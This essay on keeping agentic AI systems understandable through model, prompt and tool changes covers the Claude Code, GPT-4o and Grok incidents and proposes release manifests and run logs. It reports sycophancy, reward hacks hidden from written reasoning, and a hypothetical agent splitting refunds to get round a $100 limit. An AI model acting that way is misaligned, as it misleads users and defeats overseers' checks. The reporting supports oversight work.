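# Keeping agentic AI systems understandable as they are modified and extended

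## What an agentic system is made of and what it means to understand one

An agentic AI system is a language model together with the software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps by using tools. A chatbot stops after answering a question, whereas an agentic system handling a late delivery can look up the order, write to the courier, wait for the reply and issue a refund, choosing each step based on the last result. Companies use such systems for customer service, programming and office work, and keep changing them after release by swapping in a newer model, rewording the instructions or connecting another tool. Some changes also come from outside the company, and some systems rewrite parts of themselves.

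Any of these changes can make people's understanding of the system outdated. A developer who tested an agent in March and understood why it behaved as it did may be wrong about it by June. Keeping an agentic system understandable means building it so that developers notice when their understanding is outdated and can correct it.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. From the 1970s on, Meir Lehman formulated laws of software evolution based on his studies of how large programs grow. Under two of these laws, a program in real use must keep changing or it becomes steadily less satisfactory, and it grows more complex as it changes unless someone works to prevent that. In *Software Aging* (1994), David Parnas described how, after enough changes by people who do not understand a program's original design, nobody understands the program, including its designers.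 Peter Naur had already argued that programming is the building of a theory in the programmers' heads, which would explain why the lost understanding is so hard to recover. Machine learning makes the effects of a change harder to contain. Sculley and colleagues at Google pointed out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that a trained model mixes its inputs together, so altering one input or training setting can shift how the model uses all the rest. They called this "changing anything changes everything". Engineers can often isolate a module of ordinary software so that changes inside it do not affect the rest of the program, but the trained model at the centre of an agentic system has no such internal boundaries.

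### The parts, and one run

In an invented example, an online shop has a customer-service agent that issues refunds of up to $100 itself and escalates larger ones to a human employee.

The model is a file of numerical weights, and it produces all the agent's language. The prompt is the standing text sent to the model at every step. It contains the refund policy, the shop's name and instructions for addressing customers. The tools are functions that the model can request by name. Here one looks up an order, one issues a refund through a payment company, and one hands the case to an employee. Each tool has a written description, and the model chooses among the tools largely based on these descriptions. Memory holds information that should be kept beyond a single conversation, such as a note that a customer prefers email. The control loop is an ordinary program that calls the model, carries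 out its requests, feeds back the results and decides when to stop. Permissions determine which requests the loop will carry out.

The scaffold is everything in an agentic system except the model's weights. Many recent papers call it the "harness", and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompt and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop.

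A customer writes that a $140 coat arrived torn. The loop puts the prompt, the tool descriptions, any memory notes and the customer's message into one text, the context, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The loop checks that the request is permitted, runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a request for the escalation tool, with a short summary of the case, and the loop runs that too. The model then writes to the customer that a colleague will be in touch. Because this output contains no tool request, the loop stops. The full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and observations is called the trajectory of the run.

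A trajectory can mislead in two ways. First, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but as Anthropic notes, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Second, a request from the model is only a proposal, so a proposed refund of $140 moves no money unless the scaffold executes it. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) strictly separates the model's proposals from the actions the scaffold executes. It divides the scaffold's work into six functions, one of which is to enforce permissions, budgets and checks.

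### An agent is a pair

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write an agent as the pair (m, h), where m is the model and h, for "harness", is the scaffold. They reduce the scaffold to three procedures. C builds the context c from the current state s. U executes the model's action a, collects an observation o and updates the state. T decides when to stop. Until it does, each step t runs as follows:

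cₜ = C(sₜ),  aₜ ~ πₘ(· | cₜ),  (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", and πₘ is the model's distribution over possible responses, so the same agent can handle the same request differently each time. The model appears only in the middle term, and its only input is what C passes to it.

*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that an agent changes if and only if m or h changes. People habitually call an agent by the name of its model, but under this rule a product that has kept the same model through a year of prompt edits has become a different agent many times.

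Researchers disagree about how much the model and the scaffold each matter. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models under five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. On average, the choice of model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and run-to-run variation for 18%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. One of its examples is Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark under one scaffold and 55.4% under another. The two positions do not directly contradict each other, since Wang and colleagues did not restrict their comparison to models of similar strength, and the result probably depends on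 which models are compared.

The interaction between model and scaffold makes an agent harder to understand. Wang and colleagues removed a planning aid, a tool and display that kept the agent's plan in view, from an otherwise fixed scaffold. On browser tasks, the model GPT-OSS-120B then gave up much sooner. Its median run fell from 176.5 turns to 63, and its score dropped by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, showed no clear change in score on the same tasks. The explanation that the plan display keeps the agent going therefore fits the first model fairly well but not the second, even though the scaffold is identical.

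### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is a claim about what a system does and why, together with the evidence for it and the conditions under which it holds. A dependency of an explanation is a component or condition that must stay the same for the explanation to remain supported. Changing a dependency removes the grounds for believing the claim, so someone has to check it again, even though it may still be true.

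Explanations of AI behaviour can easily leave out what they depend on. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard bundle for explaining that behaviour, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains the explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and some signal of its reliability, such as whether replaying the run gives the same result. The packet works well for a single run, but it has no entry for what would have to change before the explanation stops applying.

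How quickly an explanation becomes outdated also depends on what it explains. If someone asks why the agent escalated the torn coat on Tuesday, the evidence is the trajectory of that run. Later changes to the system can't make a correct answer wrong, though they may make the run impossible to repeat.

A claim about a general pattern, such as that the agent escalates refunds above $100, can more easily turn out to be false because it also covers future runs. It also needs more evidence. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, so a few good runs are weak evidence. The pattern depends on every part of the model or scaffold that affects refunds.

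Other claims are about a mechanism inside the model, such as an internal signal that indicates when an amount exceeds the limit. Researchers get the evidence for these claims by measuring one particular set of weights, and a new model has different weights.

### Why methods for single predictions fall short

Researchers developed the usual tools of explainable AI for models that turn one input into one prediction. SHAP, one of the most widely used, divides credit for a prediction among the input's features. For each feature, it compares the output with and without that feature, across every combination of the other features, and averages the differences. With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations. This works for a loan model because the model can still produce a credit score when the income field is blanked out.

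*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method fails when the "features" are the parts of an agent, because most combinations of parts have no meaningful value to average. Without order lookup, the refund agent has no amount to compare with $100, and without the loop it can't run at all.

One can still apply SHAP to the model's input text at a single step, but the step where a run fails is often not the step where it went wrong. Zhu and colleagues sketch a case in which an early misreading constrains the reasoning two steps later, influences the choice of tool at step four, and causes the failure at step seven. A perfect explanation of step seven would show a reasonable action based on a false picture of the situation.

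Chaduvula and colleagues tried both approaches. On a simple classifier of job adverts, the rankings of important words stayed fairly stable when they disturbed the input, with a rank correlation of 0.86. They then took 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent and had another language model read each trajectory for six kinds of fault. Losing track of the state of the case stood out, with runs that had this fault succeeding 37.5% of the time, against 73.5% for runs without it. SHAP, applied to the fault labels, could rank the faults by how well they predicted failure overall, but it took reading the trajectory to show where a particular run had gone wrong.

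Those percentages correspond to small counts, though, at 6 of 16 runs and 25 of 34. These add up to 31 successes, but the paper's results table lists 28. The experiment also shows only a correlation, and Chaduvula and colleagues leave human checking of the labels to future work. The argument about delayed errors is stronger support here than the experiment.

### The model's own account

Language models can also write out reasons for what they do, and many agents do this before every action. The stated reasons may not be the actual explanation for the action.

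*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a usable test, which is to insert something into the input and see whether the decision changes. A faithful self-explanation mentions the insertion if and only if it changed the decision. Models often fail tests like this. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a planted hint less than 20% of the time. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models that reached opposite answers to the same question wrote nearly the same steps, with GPT-4o the one clear exception.

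Changing the scaffold, even just the wording of a tool's description, can also change what a model reports about itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four frontier models an impossible task and a tool that was described as resetting "processing strain" but did nothing. After calling it, the models rated their own strain 1.17 points lower on a seven-point scale, although the task was still impossible. The tool's description accounted for most of the effect. The setup required the models to give these ratings, so the result is weaker evidence about the reasons models give for their actions.

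There is evidence on the other side. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes an agent that must work out from a log whether a file is locked before moving it. With its own reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 4 pairs of test cases. When the experimenters substituted reasoning written for the unlocked version of the log, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs, so the written reasoning was steering the action. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models are better at identifying which parts of an input their decision rests on, though it warns against treating this as direct access to the model's reasoning. The findings on both sides are compatible, because written reasoning can influence an action and still omit other things that influenced it.

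How much a model's written reasoning leaves out can change from one version to the next. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, separate from any production model, that put training pressure directly on the written reasoning. The share of the model's reward hacks (ways of gaming the grading of a task) that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. A developer who had learned to trust the early version's reasoning would have been wrong about the later one. Written reasoning is worth keeping as evidence, preferably next to the log of what the agent did, but its reliability depends on the model.

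### Who makes the changes

Different parties often own the parts of one agent. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, list a base model, an orchestration framework, plugins, retrieval services, user memory and sub-agents, each of which may come from a different contributor. Sorting changes by who makes them is useful because that largely determines who knows about them.

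The developer edits the prompt, adds tools and changes permissions. The people who must explain the system can at least see these changes, even if the documentation lags behind, which Jenkins and colleagues report is common in ordinary software.

The model provider may retrain a model, retire it, or serve a new version under the old name. The shop's developers then have a new m without changing anything themselves. Changes from outside have already caused incidents in products with many users.

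The owner of a tool can change what it does, what it returns or how it is described. For the refund agent, the owner is the payment company, which may not know that an AI agent is among its customers.

The agent can also change the system. It may save a note to memory, write a reusable skill or, in some research systems covered by Zong and colleagues, update its own model's weights. Suppose the refund agent records that a supervisor once approved $150 for a regular customer. That note may then enter the context whenever the customer writes, even though no person decided that it should.

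### Two explanations of the refund limit

One explanation for why the agent escalates refunds above $100 is that the prompt tells it to. Another is that the refund tool rejects larger sums, so the agent turns to a human when the payment fails. Either way, the customer with the torn coat ends up with an employee, so a developer who looks only at outcomes cannot tell which explanation is right.

The trajectory can help show whether the prompt or the tool is responsible for the escalation. If it is the prompt, the agent should go straight from looking up the order to escalating it. If it is the tool, there should be an attempted refund of $140 and an error message in between. A firmer test is to delete the instruction in a test copy and see whether the agent still escalates, then restore the instruction and lift the tool's limit.

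Now the provider replaces the model. The prompt explanation depends on how the old model read and followed an instruction, so the old test runs no longer support it, though the new model may well follow the instruction just as faithfully. The tool explanation still holds, because the payment company's code rejects any single refund above $100 with the same error, whichever model requests it.

But only that much of it survives, because what the agent does after the rejection still depends on the model. A new model might escalate, tell the customer that no refund is possible, or send two refunds of $70. Wang and colleagues saw a similar difference between models when they hid tools behind a search function, which led models to make calls that the scaffold rejected. On browser tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored the same as before, while GPT-OSS-120B's score fell by 0.15, though scores varied a lot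 between runs.

Other changes affect the two explanations differently:

| Change | "The prompt tells it to" | "The refund tool rejects larger sums" |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | Needs new evidence | The limit holds; the reaction to a rejection needs new evidence |
| The developer rewords the refund policy in the prompt | Needs new evidence | The limit holds; the reaction may differ |
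| The payment company raises its limit to $500 | Still supported, if the tool's description is unchanged | False |
| The agent saves a note about an approved $150 refund | In doubt for that customer | The limit holds |

Neither explanation shows whether two $70 refunds for one coat are acceptable. To decide that, the shop needs a behaviour contract, which states the intended rule without referring to the prompt or the tool.

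A careful shop would have both the instruction and the limit, but then one can hide the failure of the other. Suppose the new model ignores the instruction, tries to refund $140, gets the error and escalates. Customers and managers see the same result as before, and the only difference is a rejected call in the log. Some months later the payment company raises its limit, and refunds of $140 start going out without anyone's approval.

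## How changes make earlier explanations false

AI companies have published accounts of real failures, including some in which one part of a system hid a fault in another, as in the refund example.

The simplest way a change can undermine an explanation is by altering a dependency. A new component can also interact with an old one so that the two fail together, even though each works alone. A provider can replace a model, or change how it runs, without telling the developers who build on it. Instructions that everyone thought were out of use can take effect again.

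People usually notice such a change because the agent gets worse at its tasks, which tests can measure. People can also lose understanding of the agent, when an explanation they rely on stops being true or no longer has evidence behind it. Either loss can happen without the other. If a developer caps the length of an agent's runs after measuring how much the cap lowers accuracy, the agent is weaker, but the developer understands it about as well as before. An agent can also score well for months while its developers are wrong about why it does.

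### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which reads and edits a project's files and runs commands. In the spring of 2026, many users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, which also affected the company's Cowork product and its kit for building agents. Developers who called the models directly saw no difference, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the weights had not changed. All three changes were therefore in the scaffold.

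| Change | In force | Models | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those who kept the default, as most did |
| A faulty routine deleted the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| The prompt gained limits on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Users of any of these models |

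By these dates, only the first two changes overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April, although InfoQ describes all three as overlapping. In those two weeks, two colleagues using the same version of Claude Code could have had agents that behaved quite differently. One who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have seen nothing wrong, while the other might have had both problems at once. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", which its staff at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

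Lowering the default reasoning effort mostly reduced performance, not users' understanding of the system. Anthropic had tested the change beforehand and found slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it explained the new default to users in a dialog. It misjudged whether users would prefer better results or shorter waits. Some users may still have understood the system less well, since anyone who missed the dialog could easily have blamed the model for the effect of a setting.

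### The agent loses its reasons

The fault that began on 26 March did more damage to understanding. Claude writes out its reasoning as it works, and the scaffold normally keeps this text in the conversation history, so the model's context at each later turn includes the reasons for its earlier edits and tool calls. If the scaffold leaves the reasoning out of the context, the model has no other record of it.

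Anthropic's engineers wanted to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. The company caches recent prompts so that the next request in a session costs less, but it drops them after a period of inactivity. A user who comes back after an hour therefore has to pay to process the whole history again. The engineers decided to shorten that history by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned, and then carry on as before.

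Their code instead repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session, so the server kept only the latest block of reasoning with each request. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and even the reasoning behind the current action disappeared. The agent kept working, but it became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The constant deletions also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why other users complained that their usage limits ran out too fast.

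Suppose a user of such a session asked why the agent had rewritten a function ten turns earlier. Normally the model could consult its recorded reasoning, which the previous section showed to be imperfect evidence. With that reasoning gone, it could only guess at a motive from the edit, and the guess might well have sounded just as convincing. This is an inference from how the fault worked, since Anthropic doesn't report any such answers.

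People outside the company could see that Claude Code's behavior had changed. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which showed the agent moving from researching first towards editing first. The earlier explanation that Claude Code reads before it writes was now outdated, but the logs didn't show which of the changes was responsible.

### Why reviews, tests and internal use missed it

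The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. One reason is that it only caused trouble in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which short tests would not normally reach. Another is that the bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's context handling, the API and the model's extended reasoning, so a reviewer looking at only one of them might have found nothing wrong. When Anthropic later tested whether models could find the bug, given the faulty changes and the other code needed to understand them, Opus 4.7 found it but Opus 4.6 did not.

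Two unrelated experiments also complicated the diagnosis. One, an internal-only test of message queuing, made the fault harder to reproduce. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The engineers had good evidence that the feature worked in the sessions they tried. They didn't know that this result depended on a display setting, and they had no obvious reason to suspect it. A list of dependencies contains only those someone has thought of, so even a careful developer can miss one. Anthropic's remedies include having more of its staff use the exact version customers use.

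### Why testing changes one at a time is not enough

Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to the prompt asking for at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic ran internal tests for several weeks and found no regressions, meaning things that worked before a change and fail after it. It released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

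While investigating the complaints, the engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they took the line out. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give the usual variation between runs, so the figure only roughly indicates the damage. But it was enough to undermine the belief that the line shortened replies without affecting code quality.

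According to Anthropic, the line caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes". Developers often test a change by adding it to the existing system and comparing the results, which can miss problems that only appear when changes are combined. If three changes can each be on or off, there are eight configurations. Testing each change alone covers the original system and three others, but leaves the three pairs and the combination of all three untested.

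A developer can predict the untested results only by assuming that the effects add up. Let Q(a, b) be the agent's score, where a and b are 1 if a change is on and 0 if it is off. The interaction between the two changes is

I = Q(1, 1) − Q(1, 0) − Q(0, 1) + Q(0, 0)

If the interaction I between two changes is zero, testing each change alone is enough to predict the agent's score with both. Suppose the agent scores 80 with neither change, 80 with either one alone and 74 with both. The single tests predict 80 for the pair, so I is −6, and the drop doesn't show up in either test. With n changes there are 2ⁿ configurations, and testing the unchanged agent and each change alone covers n + 1 of them. For ten changes, that is 11 out of 1,024.

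Going by the dates of the three Claude Code changes, users had five of the eight possible configurations: none of the changes, each one alone, and the lower effort together with the deleted reasoning. That combination might well have been worse than the two changes' separate effects added together, because the agent reasoned less and then also lost the reasoning it had done. Anthropic has not published a measurement of the combination. Eight is also an undercount, since the limits on length interacted with other lines of the prompt, each of which can also be on or off.

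Testing a release as a whole helps, but a single release of Claude Code contains several configurations, because users choose their own model and effort level and some leave sessions idle. Testing the finished combination also shows whether it works without showing which part is responsible. Ablation is better suited to finding the responsible part because it shows what a line does in the presence of all the others. However, if either of two lines is enough to cause the harm, removing only one changes nothing, so removing lines one at a time won't identify either as a cause.

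A test of combined changes also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update of 25 April 2025 that made the model GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI usually tests adjustments to training separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model before release. Each adjustment in this update had looked beneficial by itself. One rewarded the model for responses that users had given a thumbs-up. In OpenAI's early assessment, the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

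The combined model did well in OpenAI's evaluations and in a small user trial. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model and began withdrawing it three days later. The old model's restraint had depended on the balance between reward signals, which the changes had upset.

### A workaround that hid a second bug

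Some explanations are wrong before anything changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults from August and September 2025 in the machines and software that run its models. One fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Another, a routing error that began on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this error much more common. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and in the worst hour 16% of requests were misrouted. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but the engineers didn't immediately connect the two.

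Both of these faults mainly reduced performance. A third fault, in the software that picks each next token (a word or part of a word), is the best example in these cases of a mistaken explanation.

The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software chooses among the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that on one type of chip the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when randomness was set to zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the calculation's mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, which could make different steps rank different tokens as the most probable. On 26 August they released a fix and removed the workaround, because they believed they had dealt with the root cause.

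Removing the workaround exposed a different bug that it had been accidentally hiding. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, but this method returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations. The bug was hard to study because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

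The engineers' explanation was based on a real mismatch in number formats, but they wrongly thought it covered everything the workaround did. This mistake did not harm users while the workaround remained in place, and it would have been hard to discover by watching the system run. The explanation proved incomplete when the engineers later made a change to clean up the code.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so high scores would not have ruled them out.

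### Old instructions come back into use

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code upstream of Grok, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly brought deprecated instructions back into use and was live for 16 hours.

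xAI found the harmful lines by ablation. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, instead of refusing or answering responsibly. The statement gives no measurements for the separate lines, so readers have to take the company's word for which ones mattered.

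An explanation of Grok's behaviour based on its current instructions would have been wrong during those 16 hours. On 9 July Elon Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which described the behaviour fairly but didn't explain why Grok had become so compliant overnight. To find the cause, xAI had to look at what the model was actually receiving. Engadget reports that the company has since removed the old code and begun publishing Grok's prompt.

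### When the developers have changed nothing

xAI and Anthropic could at least search through their own recent changes. Developers who rent a model from another company often can't. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering, and then surveyed 80 others. They call one of the problems "change nothing, change everything", after the older principle of Sculley and colleagues that changing anything changes everything. A team leaves its code, prompts and tools alone, the provider updates the model, and the agent plans or uses its tools differently.

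A team can lose understanding of an agent even as the agent improves. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that mechanisms built to compensate for a model's old weaknesses can become redundant. Another said such mechanisms had become "shackles" on a stronger model. The team may still believe the agent would fail without them, and has no reason to check while the agent's score is rising.

A falling score can be hard to interpret too. One interviewee could get different results from two runs of the same model and scaffold, and so couldn't tell a flaw in the scaffold from chance. The study relies on personal accounts from 20 people, 15 of whom worked at large technology companies. It is good evidence that people who build agents run into the problem, but it doesn't measure how often a provider's update causes it.

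Providers make it difficult to detect silent changes, which alter a model's behaviour without an error, a new version number or a notice. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model providers disclose. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two publish a list showing which dated version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one described in the published safety tests. Abraham and Bucknall examined only disclosure, so their findings do not show how much the models changed.

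*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour changed while its version stayed the same. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decided how much to invest in a startup in 5,400 runs that varied the founder's name and university. A year later, Facchini sent the same prompts to the same dated version. The model's preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French over White American names had fallen from 0.30 to zero. The nine effects tested had together changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no individual change passed the strictest test. A repeat five weeks later gave results similar to the second round's, which makes it less likely that the model simply varies a lot from run to run.

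The cause is unknown. Facchini distinguishes "version drift", where the provider runs the same model differently, from "product drift", where the name comes to stand for another model or the provider withdraws it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, and these changes can alter a model's output. The experiment could not show which kind of drift had occurred, and there was no server record from 2025 to confirm which model had answered. Product drift does happen with other model names. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced this in its changelog, but the response a customer receives doesn't indicate the change.

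Facchini found no contract that promises customers a stable model. Chip makers solved a similar problem long ago. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Native Computing Architecture* that a chip's instruction set fixes what programs can rely on, so a manufacturer can redesign the chip and old programs still run. A language model has no equivalent, so a developer who records a model's name has not fully specified how it behaves.

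Broad claims seem to last longer than precise ones. The preference for elite universities appeared in all sixteen of Facchini's comparable runs, across five providers, though its size varied a good deal. A developer who had concluded that such models favour founders from elite universities would still have been right a year later, but would have needed a new measurement to know the exact figure for a particular model.

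### Tools that change under the same name

A tool's owner can cause the same trouble without changing what the tool does. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay et al., 2026) uses the term "interface drift" for changes in how a tool appears to the model while its function stays the same. For example, the owner may rename the tool's parameters or leave outdated examples in its description, or someone may add other tools with similar descriptions. Adding a tool doesn't affect an ordinary program that calls an existing one by name, but an agent chooses by reading the descriptions, so it may start using the new tool for requests that used to go to the old one. An explanation of why the agent picks a certain tool therefore depends on all the other tools it can see.

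Many agents now connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard with a public registry of tool servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the registry that had more than one version. About half (51.1%) had changed what they advertised. Kraishan classes 40.6% as having changed silently, meaning that their identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. For 370 servers (4.2%), requests under the same name now went to a different host.

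The 40.6% probably overstates how many of these changes would affect an agent, because it counts every rewritten description, even harmless ones. The census could also miss important changes, since the registry keeps no record of the definitions of individual tools, which include their descriptions. A developer who wants to know in June how a tool was described in March needs to have saved a copy.

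## Recording what changed and why

Old tool descriptions are only part of what someone needs to understand in June what the refund agent did in March. They need a release manifest listing the parts the agent had then, a run log of the relevant conversation, and a rationale record of why the developers set the agent up that way. Teams often keep one of the three and assume that they could work out the rest from it.

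### The release manifest

A release manifest records the exact versions of the model, prompts, tools, policies and tests deployed together. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, makes it the unit of rollback, so a team undoing a bad release restores everything in the previous manifest, not just the prompt. When a provider retires a model, Song treats the forced move to its replacement as a release too, with its own manifest and fresh tests, even if the company hasn't changed any code.

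The manifests for two releases of the refund agent might look like this:

| Entry | Release 7, 2 March | Release 8, 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider's January version | Provider's May version |
| Reasoning effort | Medium | Medium |
| Prompt | Version 31 | Version 32 |
| Order-lookup tool | Version 4 | Version 5 |
| Refund tool | Version 2, limit of $100 per refund | Version 2, limit of $100 per refund |
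| Escalation tool | Version 1 | Version 1 |
| Control loop and permissions | Version 12 | Version 12 |
| Rules for writing to memory | Version 3 | Version 3 |
| Behaviour contract | Version 1.2 | Version 1.3 |
| Tests passed | 118 of 120 | 121 of 124 |
| Reasons for changes | Records 14 and 15 | Records 16, 17 and 18 |

The manifest shows that the June agent has a new model, prompt and lookup tool, and the same refund tool. It can't show what difference any of these changes made, and several happened together. It also can't list what is in the agent's memory, which changes with every conversation.

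"Version 32" of the prompt is useful only if the team has kept the text the model received, and the source files may not show that text. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) ran 1,886 releases of five programming agents in clean environments, replaced the model provider with a local server, and saved the first request each release sent to its main model. They point out that editing one line of code can send the model a different prompt file without changing either file. Text can also come from another software package, or appear only when a certain setting is on.

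In the latest Claude Code release, the system prompt made up only 13% of the captured request, while tool definitions made up 77%. An earlier release, 2.1.69, replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding tools, and the next release restored them a day later. A manifest listing only the model and the system prompt would have missed both changes. Any team could capture its own releases this way, although the first request omits instructions that an agent loads later in a run.

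The model entry is harder to make precise. If the shop runs an open-weight model itself, it can record a hash of the model file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes storing this hash together with the batch size, the numerical precision and the type of processor. Such details can matter, since one of the Anthropic bugs described earlier appeared only with some batch sizes.

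A customer who rents a model has no file to fingerprint. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) suggests that the provider could instead issue a certificate tying the model's name to a particular version of its service. This is only a concept, and the customer would still have to trust the provider. Until something like it exists, the model entry in most manifests is a name that the provider may have reused for a different version.

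Both proposals extend the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that companies use to find, for example, every product containing a library with a known security hole. A list of models alone leaves out much of an agent. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) reports that, across more than 3,000 company accounts, the AI systems Snyk detected were about three times as large as the model lists indicated once the components around the models were counted. Snyk is a security vendor with an interest in finding such gaps. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) argues that the most important item missing for agents is what the system is allowed to do. If the shop raised the agent's refund authority from $100 to $1,000, an ordinary list of components might not change.

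### The run log

A run log covers one execution of the agent. In Song's method, the log links the run to its release manifest, its inputs, the evidence and tool responses the agent received, the scaffold's decisions and the trajectory. For the refund agent, it should also contain any memory notes that entered the context.

If the log for the refund agent shows no earlier refunds on an order, a reader needs to know whether the lookup found none or failed. Song therefore records whether each lookup returned a value, found nothing, failed or returned outdated information. Song also records every action the model proposed, including those the scaffold refused. As in the earlier refund example, a rejected call may be the only sign that a new model is ignoring an instruction. The Claude Code failures are a reason to also log the user's settings and any active experiments.

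The log should also identify the source of each piece of text. Paixão and colleagues found that two scaffolds, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, put some of their own text into messages labelled as the user's. Both also sometimes insert the reply "Got it. Thanks for the context!" under the model's label, although the model never produced it. Someone reading such a log months later could easily attribute the scaffold's text to the user or the model.

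A good run log shows what the agent did and what information it had, but not whether the action was right, which depends on what the shop wanted. It also can't show what the agent would have done with a different prompt, so it is weak evidence about causes.

### The reason for each change

Many teams record the reason for a change, if at all, in a commit message, the short note a programmer attaches when saving code changes. Song asks for much more when an automated optimiser proposes a change to an agent: the failed runs that prompted it, the exact modification, the parts of the contract it affects, the test cases and a way to undo it. Changes proposed by people need the same information, since later developers will have the same questions about them.

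The refund agent's record 17 explains the new version of the prompt:

| Record 17 | 4 June |
|---|---|
| Change | The prompt now says to count earlier refunds on an order towards the $100 limit |
| Problem | When the refund tool rejected $140, the May model sent two refunds of $70 in 9 of 40 test runs |
| Intended behaviour | Contract 1.3: the limit applies to the whole order |
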